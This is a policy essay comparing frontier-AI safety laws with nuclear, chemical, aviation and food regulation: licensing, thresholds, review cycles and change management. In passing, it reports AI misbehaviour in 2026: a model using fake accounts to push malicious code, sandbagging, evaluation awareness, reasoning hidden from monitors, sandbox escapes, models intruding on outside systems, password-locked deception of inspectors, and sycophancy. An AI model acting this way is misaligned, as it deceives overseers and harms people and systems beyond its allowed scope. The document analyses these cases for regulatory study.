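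This makes a good result hard to interpret. In the British incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement would mean that the newer models are safer outside a test only if training caused it.

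Models might also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by late 2025 that some models could do this when told to, but it had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously.

Testers can partly check for both problems by reading a model's written reasoning, where the possibility of a test may come up. That check is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the study behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tracked several properties that monitors depend on to catch a system when it does something wrong. Many of them were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

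In one experiment, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately covered a wider range of tasks and put Astra's limit somewhere between eight minutes and an hour. The same researchers had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

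The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less its written reasoning reveals. In another AISI experiment, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

They also asked models to escape simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can do. The monitor saw only the models' actions. Recent models escaped the weakest sandbox undetected much more often than earlier models had, but the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The escape rate excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and one model refused in most of its runs. The rate therefore measures how well a model can escape when it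 tries, but not how often it would try.

### Ability is only part of risk

Suppose a regulator wanted to calculate the risk of a cyberattack from the published figures. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests, so 8.5% got through. If an attacker had the same chance on every attempt and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once with this probability:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

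The real figure could be much lower, because OpenAI monitors accounts and can block them, or higher, if the attacker is more skilful than the testers. The calculation also leaves out how many people would try, what they would attack and who would stop them.

In its risk reports, Anthropic tries to make the whole argument from abilities to harm. The August 2026 edition raised the rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

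Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, the conclusion that risk is low may stop holding as models improve, a problem that a containment building doesn't have as long as its reactor stays the same size.

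The argument is also difficult to check because it expresses probabilities in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with four lines of evidence, each of which makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. In an invented example where the odds start even and each piece divides them by three, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four pieces share one weakness, such as relying on tests that the model recognised as tests, they may be worth little more than one piece, which would leave the probability near 25%. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument, but readers can't put their own figures into a verbal argument as they could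 with a fault tree.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold can be a matter of opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-driven research had been low in mid-July, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. If two engineers disagreed about whether a tank held 25 tonnes, they could settle it with a calibrated scale. METR also relied on evidence that outsiders can't see. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

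### Training computation as AI's tonnage

AI does have one measure that works much like tonnage. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and a common approximation is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *T* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold in the American state laws.

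The developer knows how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and an official could check the figure from the hardware. For example, if 50,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The measurement is repeatable and, if the official has access to records of the chips, needn't depend much on the firm's goodwill.

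The amount of computation used to train a model is less closely linked to harm than the quantity of a chemical is. A given quantity of chlorine stays equally poisonous over time. More computation has generally produced more capable models, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. In 2024 Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using about an eighth of the computation, and fall below the threshold in all three states.

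Thresholds based on training computation also don't count the computation a model does during use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, and none of that work adds to its training total. A small model trained specifically on biological data could also be dangerous in its field while remaining far below both the American and the European thresholds.

These faults would be serious in a limit, but they matter less in the laws, which use training computation to decide who must write a plan. Tonnage is imperfect too because it ignores who lives nearby, but the safety report then covers what it leaves out. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A legislature that relies on computation needs a power like this, or it will have to revise the threshold often.

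### Should the law set a number for risk?

AI developers currently decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In all four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and developers must show that they meet it. AI companies, by contrast, mostly respond to loosely defined conditions with loosely defined actions.

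*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a method modelled on aviation. A public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which it applies. A statistical test then determines whether the system meets that limit. The test makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system becomes in its most likely wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to those scores, adjusting them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a change would cause an error. Averaging these estimates over many inputs gives an error rate for the whole system.

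The proposal usefully separates a political question, how much risk to accept, from an engineering one. It also lets an outsider run the test without seeing inside the model. Researchers could calculate the exact answer for small networks used to avoid aircraft collisions, and the estimates were within 1% of it. Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system.

This method doesn't transfer well to the catastrophes that frontier AI frameworks address, though. It covers random errors and excludes deliberate attacks, while much of the concern about AI and weapons is about deliberate misuse. It also requires a defined range of inputs and a clear definition of a wrong answer, and a general-purpose model has neither.

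The arithmetic is another obstacle. To limit the error in the averaged rate, the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. For 95% confidence that an average of *n* independent samples lies within *e* of the true rate, it requires:

*n* = ln(40) / (2*e*²)

Estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 samples, which is feasible, but estimating it to within one in a billion takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. More specialised methods need fewer samples for rare events, but by the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion still takes 3 billion trials without a failure. Aviation avoids this problem by combining the failure rates of independent parts, but nobody knows how to divide a language model into such parts.

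The broader objection to numerical limits is that AI doesn't yet have the science to support them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague for outsiders to verify cleanly, and argues that companies and investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence. Shared standards could follow.

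Cotra's argument is convincing about loss of control, but a regulator can set some numerical limits without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. A dairy controls the temperature and time of pasteurization, and an inspector can check both without calculating the chance that a particular bottle will make someone ill. A law could similarly set limits on a developer's safeguards, such as how quickly a monitor must detect a planted attack or how many days a filter may run without a test. An inspector could have found Anthropic's classifier gap that way. These limits would be less well founded than the dairy's, because food scientists know how many bacteria survive 15 seconds at 72°C, while nobody knows how much harm a monitor prevents by raising the alarm in an hour instead of a day.

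## What difference does the lack of an operating licence make?

Nuclear operators, offshore oil companies and aircraft makers need official permission before they can start, but no AI developer in the United States or the European Union needs it to train or release a model.

When a firm needs a licence as well as a safety plan, officials can refuse permission before the hazard exists, and the firm has to persuade them to grant it. Under a law that requires only a plan, the firm can go ahead despite doubts about safety unless somebody stops it. This difference matters for AI because tests often leave a developer unable to rule a danger out. A licensing authority could refuse a model for that reason alone, whereas an American attorney general would have to show that the developer had broken the law or its own framework.

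### Which industries need permission first?

American nuclear regulation is among the stricter regimes. Since 1989, a company has been able to apply for a single licence to build and run a reactor before construction begins. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished station must pass, and the company can't load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that it has passed them. In the Fermi case, Justice Douglas worried that officials would struggle to refuse a reactor somebody had already paid for. The single licence partly answers that worry because both sides know in advance what would justify a refusal.

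Refusals under the older two-step procedure were rare. In January 1984 a licensing board refused to license the nearly finished Byron station in Illinois because it had no confidence in the checks on some contractors' work. The company reinspected the work, and the board approved the station later that year. The NRC can also shut down a licensed station. In March 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room, although no accident had happened.

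Britain's offshore regulator accepts a safety case once it is satisfied with the operator's arrangements for controlling major hazards, and the operator stays responsible for the platform's safety. The regulator must also accept any material change to the case. When the government introduced these rules, existing platforms kept producing while their operators wrote safety cases, which they had to submit by November 1993 and get accepted by November 1995. A government could phase in advance acceptance for AI in the same way, without first taking existing models off the market.

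The FAA approves a new aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. When its standard rules don't cover a feature, it writes "special conditions". The Airbus A380 needed 32 of them, according to *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which proposes licensing AI models in much the same way. Certification still depends heavily on what the manufacturer tells officials. Salvador notes that Boeing hid what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a federal fraud charge.

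Other firms can start work without anyone approving their plans. An American chemical site can begin once it files its risk management plan. The EPA may audit the plan later and order revisions, and it can act faster if a release imminently threatens people. Most American food processors also begin without approval, but they can't sell food unless they are registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can suspend a plant's registration if its products could make people seriously ill, and first did so in 2012, to a peanut butter maker in New Mexico.

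Meat plants fall between industries that need an operating licence and those that don't. A new plant must write its HACCP plan before the Department of Agriculture will assign inspectors, and the first grant of inspection is conditional for up to 90 days while the plant shows that the plan works. After that, the department can still close the plant by withdrawing its inspectors, because the plant can't sell meat without their mark. A federal appeals court limited this power in 2001, when it held that the department couldn't close a Texas beef grinder merely for failing *Salmonella* tests, because the law covered insanitary conditions in the plant and the bacteria might have arrived with the meat.

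| Regime | Permission before starting | Power to stop the activity later |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Operating licence | Yes |
| UK offshore platforms | Acceptance of the safety case | Yes |
| US aircraft designs | Type certificate | Yes, by grounding the aircraft |
| EU chemical sites | Officials examine the report first | Yes, and they must use it if precautions are seriously deficient |
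| US meat plants | Grant of inspection | Yes, by withdrawing inspectors |
| Other US food plants | Registration only | Yes, by suspending the registration |
| US chemical sites | None for the plan | Yes, in an imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | None | Yes, by restricting or recalling the model |
| AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | None | None for any agency |

Many hazardous plants open without anyone approving their safety plans, so AI's lack of an operating licence is not that unusual. The three American AI laws are unusual because they don't let officials order a dangerous model off the market. An attorney general might be able to get an injunction under a more general law, but a judge would have to agree first.

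### What happens if a framework is weak or ignored?

A developer with a vague framework may not be breaking any law, as long as it covers the required topics and publishes the result, but it can be fined for ignoring its own framework. In California the fine can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also relies on fines.

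These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year, the threshold for the full duties, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Suppose its framework required it to halt a model at a cost of $100 million. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum Californian fine of $1 million for one violation, breaking the commitment would be a hundred times cheaper. A court might count several violations, and the company would also suffer bad publicity and perhaps private lawsuits, but the fine alone gives it little reason to halt the model.

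Officials have more power over a firm when they must approve its next product. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which Salvador quotes, observes that drug companies make most of their profit from new medicines, so even a very profitable company has good reason to behave well towards the agency that will judge its next one. Frontier developers also depend on new products, so a developer that cheated on one application could face a slower and stricter review of its next model while competitors moved ahead.

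European officials have stronger powers than American ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and, if those aren't enough, to evaluate the model. It can require the provider to fix a breach or reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. All of this happens after the provider has decided to release the model, so the European system resembles the American chemical rule, but with much larger penalties.

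The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their models' intrusions as early as that month. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The attacks did reach the real world, but the companies can reply that the exception is meant for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, whereas they had meant to run a simulation. The argument for exclusion is weaker for any model that was already on sale when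 the test took place, because the exclusion covers only work before release. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover the kind of testing in which the 2026 incidents happened.

### Certification from first design to last use

Salvador describes in some detail how an AI licence could work. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would follow each large model through five phases, and the developer would need the agency's approval to move from one to the next.

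1. During early design, the developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Projects above 10²⁶ operations enter the scheme, and the agency can also call in smaller ones with unusual features.
2. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the design and the data, forecasts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, and shows that its data centres are secure. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application.
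3. During training, the developer tests the model at those points. If the model does better than forecast, the developer has to revise its predictions and may have to tighten security, and the board can order a pause. Meanwhile the two sides agree on a list of safety requirements, the "certification basis", and on an experiment to check each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and argues that the model meets every requirement. Officials have full access to the model. They repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which, and can add private tests of their own. If they approve, they issue a document that sets out where and how the developer may use the model, and any other use is illegal.
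5. Once the model is in use, the developer keeps testing it and reports incidents. Inspectors visit, and the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate.

The scheme borrows most of this from aircraft certification, which Salvador recommends partly because American airlines have a good safety record. That record also reflects pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation, so it can't show how much certification would achieve by itself. The best reason for the design is that it starts before training, because an official who first sees a model at its release can't do anything about a theft or an escape that has already happened.

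### What politicians and companies have proposed

California's proposal of November 2026 is less demanding. The governor recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. As the governor's office describes them, the measures do not include a permit that developers must obtain first. They are still recommendations, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

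In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities, with common tests and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Lehane doesn't ask for the law to impose evaluation gates before deployment, although Stanciuc (2026) reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, that the company wanted this. The only gate Lehane mentions is one that OpenAI set for itself, the alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before wider internal use.

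Lehane refers readers to a blueprint that OpenAI published in June. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan (2026), who reproduces and criticises the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the rule would therefore constrain developers least when the evaluators were busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead.

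American drug law once had a similar default. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by making firms submit evidence of safety, but a new drug could still go on sale if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 the application for thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, went to Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer. She kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a drug now needs the agency's approval before it can be sold.

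Anthropic published its proposal about a week after OpenAI's. Khan reports that it would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Both companies accept mandatory testing, but only Anthropic's plan lets the government act on the result.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much stricter. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models (summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permit system for working on advanced AI at all. The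 agency's head could adjust the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed, and would have complete access to the companies' buildings and computers. Individuals who evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill would make superintelligence illegal, with or without a permit. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably cover models already in use. A permit system can't work smoothly if it's unclear which systems need a permit and which are banned. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

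### What would a developer have to prove?

A licensing authority needs to know what counts as passing, and the FAA's requirements can be exact. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a company launching a rocket must show that the expected number of casualties is no more than one per 10,000 launches.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI can offer anything comparable. They write, in a passage Salvador quotes, that approval regulation belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks". A drug company can give a medicine to thousands of patients and count how many have heart attacks. They also warn that regulators tend to set standards as if no future harm could be worse than those they have seen. Salvador largely accepts the criticism and rates two problems as "deep", meaning that licensing will fail without much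 more research: writing a complete list of requirements, and showing that a model meets them.

Whether a licence helps depends on how good the tests are. Suppose that 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, and that the official test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The authority then stops four dangerous models and delays nine or ten safe ones, which many people would consider worthwhile. If the test catches only 20% of the dangerous models, the authority delays just as many safe ones, but four dangerous models reach the public with a government certificate. Users may then take fewer precautions because they trust the certificate.

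Officials would also have to make sure a company was running the model they had tested. Salvador cites research in which a model imitates a weaker one unless given a password, so a dishonest developer could show inspectors the weak version.

I would put more weight on these problems for a licence to release a model than for a licence to train one.

The AEC had no proof that early reactors were safe either, so it relied on conditions it could check, such as distance and a gas-tight building. An AI regulator could similarly check a developer's safeguards, such as data-centre security, before training starts. These safeguards wouldn't show that the model was safe, but they would limit the damage if it wasn't. Salvador's training authorisation relies partly on checks of this kind, but also on forecasts of what the model will be able to do, and experts have recently got such forecasts badly wrong.

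### Would licences protect incumbents and delay good models?

Large companies can afford a licence more easily than new ones. Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which would spare start-ups for as long as they stayed small. Khan replies that start-ups would then face the burden just as they tried to join the leaders, and that its size depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the evaluation. Salvador considers the harm to small firms a fairly easy problem, since few of them can afford to train a frontier model.

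That could change quickly if the threshold stays fixed. Besides the eight-month halving in the computation needed for a given level of performance, Salvador cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. The first trend cuts the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 2.8 a year and the second by about 1.4, so together they cut it by about 4. A level that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost, after *n* years:

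$150 million / 4ⁿ

After four years the cost would be about $590,000, which many small firms and university departments could afford. A regulator that licensed every model with the dangerous ability would then have thousands of applicants, but licensing only the largest training runs would leave out models that everyone had considered dangerous a few years earlier. Salvador suggests tiers, with a simple report for small projects and full certification for the largest.

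Salvador takes delay more seriously. An FDA team usually takes six to ten months to review a new drug, after clinical trials that can last up to a decade. Under Salvador's scheme, officials and developers would save time by agreeing on the requirements while the model was still training. Regulators also have a reason to be slow, because people blame them if they approve a product that kills, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good drug. Delaying a useful AI model could also do harm that few people notice, for instance by leaving software flaws unrepaired.

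### Models that never leave the company

A licence required only for release would not cover a model that the developer kept for internal use. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

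The incidents of 2026 support Anthropic on this point, since the models attacked outside systems during tests inside the companies. A licence required only for release could make the problem worse, because it would give developers a reason to keep their most dangerous models in-house and use them for research, where fewer outsiders would see what the models did.

Industrial licensing usually begins before a product is sold. A nuclear operator needs a licence to run the reactor, whether or not anyone buys the electricity. An aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate to fly a prototype, and must test it over open water or thinly populated areas. A drug company must apply to the FDA before it gives a new compound to its first human volunteer. A rule that placed no restrictions on AI developers until release would be looser than any of these.

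California's law, in the text published by the law firm Sidley, requires only summaries of the risk from internal use, and nobody has to approve them. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally sceptical of new AI rules, considers it sensible in principle to make developers evaluate an internal model before they use it to build its successor, but doubts that their own assessment would be enough. Another proposal would require three to nine months of public use before a model could do internal research. Lorica finds this less convincing, because ordinary use wouldn't reveal what a model might do with access to a company's research tools and training systems.

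Any such rule needs a clear point at which it applies, because developers have to use a model a little to test it. That point could be before wider internal use, which is when OpenAI evaluated Astra, or when a model first gets access to the code and computers that the company uses to train other models.

An operating licence would be harder to enforce than rules on training. A large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that officials have a fair chance of noticing it, but copying a finished model to another team's computers leaves almost no outward trace. Salvador considers secret internal deployment another deep problem and relies mainly on whistleblowers, noting that a Volkswagen employee defied supervisors to tell regulators about the company's emissions software.

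### Should transparency come first?

Supporters of lighter rules can argue that governments should make developers publish more before requiring them to get permission. One reason is that modest rules may be easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Officials could also start on publication requirements at once. Khan considers these the part of OpenAI's blueprint closest to ready, because templates already exist from companies, California and the European code. Finally, a licensing authority set up today might write poor tests into law, and several years of published results would help it choose better ones.

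The strength of the argument depends on what companies publish. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would write its framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact. Khan recommends that the developer also file a complete version confidentially with a regulator, who could check what the public version left out and settle disputes over redactions. Europe's AI Office already receives such a version.

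It is reasonable to require transparency before requiring a full licence to release models, because officials need some standard of safety to refuse a licence fairly, and nobody yet knows what a developer should have to prove. The case for postponing a power to order emergency shutdowns is weaker, since officials would need only good evidence of danger, which tests can already provide in some cases. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. His own recommendations now include something similar.

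The power to stop a model helps only if someone notices the danger in time. A shutdown order issued when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert would have come about a week too late to protect Hugging Face.

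## Can safety plans be reviewed as fast as AI models change?

Officials who rely on an old plan can also act too late. A chemical works may run the same equipment for thirty years, while AI developers replace their main models every few months. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow to act. On this view, a plan that officials review every five years will mostly describe models that nobody uses any more.

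Industrial firms keep their plans up to date between five-year reviews mainly through management of change, which makes them check an alteration before they carry it out. The AI laws require regular reviews more often than the industrial laws do, but they are much weaker on checking changes, which matters more than how often plans are reviewed.

### How often does each law require a review?

The European Union's Seveso Directive requires operators of upper-tier chemical sites to review their safety reports at least every five years. In France, operators do this by writing a "review notice" (Tillier, Bolvin and Vallée, 2022, *The Periodical Review of Safety Report in France for Upper-tier Seveso Establishments*). The US Code of Federal Regulations sets the same five-year limit for chemical risk management plans.

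The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires American offshore operators to have an outside audit within two years of starting their safety programme and every three years after that. Their own managers must also review the programme at least once a year. European nuclear operators must reassess the safety of each plant at least every ten years. Instead of a ten-year review, the United States relies on inspectors stationed at each nuclear plant and a review when the licence comes up for renewal.

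The AI laws set shorter review and update intervals. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must publish any materially changed framework, with the reasons for the change, within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Illinois has the same yearly review and 30-day limit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and New York also requires a yearly review. Signatories of the European code assess their frameworks at least yearly and update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

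OpenAI released at least four main models in 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is about one every 13 weeks. The table shows how many models would come out at that pace between reviews.

| Rule | Longest interval | Models released in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU nuclear safety reassessment | 10 years | 40 |
| EU chemical safety report | 5 years | 20 |
| US chemical risk management plan | 5 years | 20 |
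| US offshore audit | 3 years | 12 |
| Framework review in the three states and the EU code | 1 year | 4 |
| EU Model Report for a leading model | 6 months | 2 |
| California summary of internal-use risk | 3 months, by default | 1 |
| Publishing a changed framework in California or Illinois | 30 days | 1 in about a third of cases |

The count of four is low because it leaves out smaller models and unannounced updates. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported in 2025 that developers were updating their models' weights almost weekly. At that rate, a five-year cycle would cover about 260 versions.

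A review every five years would be too infrequent to be the only check on a frontier model. A yearly review is more reasonable for a framework, because the framework sets out how a company handles all its models and doesn't need to change with each one.

### How a chemical plant handles a change

In March 1974, workers at the Flixborough chemical works in England found a crack in one of a row of six large reactors. The company removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. Nobody properly calculated whether the pipe could withstand the forces on it, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. On 1 June the pipe gave way, causing an explosion that killed 28 people.

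The pipe had been in use for about two months. A review held every five years would have had roughly a one in thirty chance of falling within that time.

Management of change is meant to catch this kind of mistake. The American rules for chemical plants, as FindLaw reproduces them, apply to changes in chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Suppose a chlorine works wants to fit a faster pump for filling tankers:

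1. The firm decides whether the new pump is a "replacement in kind". If it matches the old one, the procedure doesn't apply. A faster pump doesn't match, so the firm continues.
2. Before anyone fits the pump, engineers set out the technical reason for it and its effect on safety and health. Faster filling might burst a hose or overfill a tanker before the operator can react.
3. They work out which operating procedures have to change, how long the change will take or last, and who must authorise it.
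4. The firm informs and trains the affected workers, including contractors, before the pump starts.
5. If the change is large enough to require a new hazard analysis, the firm sends the government an updated plan within six months.

The offshore rules also apply this procedure to personnel changes. OpenAI's failure to pass on one team's warning signs about its agents shows why that can matter.

Most of these checks are quick because the firm does them itself, and officials only have to read about the important ones. The European Union requires chemical operators to inform the authority of important changes in advance. A Californian developer can change its framework and tell the public up to 30 days later. It could weaken a threshold, release a model under the weaker threshold and publish its reasons after people had started using the model.

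### When does a change need permission?

Nuclear operators make far too many changes for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve each one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out which changes they can make without its approval. Operators compare each proposed change with the station's safety analysis report, the document that supported its licence.

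The operator asks whether the proposal would affect how a piece of equipment does its job, how staff control it, or the analysis showing that it works. Repainting the canteen, for example, would not. If the proposal would, the operator checks whether it would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. Changing these limits requires approval.

The operator then applies eight tests, and failing any one of them means that it needs a licence amendment before it goes ahead:

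- Four ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already in the report, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction already in it.
- Two ask whether it could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover.
- One asks whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material.
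- One asks whether the operator is departing from the method of analysis that it used to show the station was safe.

If the change passes all eight tests, the operator can make it without approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator must keep a written record of why no approval was needed and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

For example, an operator might want to replace the old controls on two emergency pumps with identical digital ones. The new controls may break down less often, so the change could pass the tests about likelihood. But an error in their shared software could stop both pumps at once. If the safety report assumed that only one pump would fail, this is a malfunction with a new result, and the operator needs approval for the change.

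The test about methods exists because a firm can make a risk seem smaller by calculating it differently. In 1997 the NRC's staff advised that an operator had to use the same valid method to analyse the station before and after a change, and couldn't justify the change by comparing results from two different methods.

The NRC now proposes to relax this part of the rule. Under *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, its proposal, an operator could change its methods without prior review if it had an acceptable programme for checking them and measuring their uncertainty. Operators could also use calculated changes in core damage frequency to show that an increase in risk was minimal. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls the wider package possibly the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The package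 still appeared to be pending in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major one finalised under the same presidential order.

### What would count as a change to an AI model?

California requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The statute doesn't define that phrase. It requires the developer's framework to explain how the company decides what qualifies, so each developer largely determines which changes require a new report. The report can also come out at the same time as the model, which leaves outsiders no time to react before the release.

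At least four kinds of change could make a model more dangerous.

Even a modest update to a model's training can alter its behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse poor decisions. OpenAI's automated tests and trials with users had looked good, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days. Similar test scores don't show that two versions behave alike, so it's hard to say what would count as a replacement in kind for a model.

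A developer could make a model more dangerous without changing its parameters, by raising the limit on how long it may work and so how much computation it can use. A developer that stopped its own tests after an hour would learn little about runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the British test network.

A model that can only answer questions can't break into a server by itself, but the same model can if it gets new tools, namely a web connection and a way to run code. The intrusions of 2026 all depended on internet access, and in most of them nobody had decided to provide it.

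When a developer releases a model to the public after a trial with a few chosen organisations, many more people can try to misuse it, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Safeguards that stop most attempts may be adequate for a hundred vetted users but too weak once a hundred million unvetted people have access.

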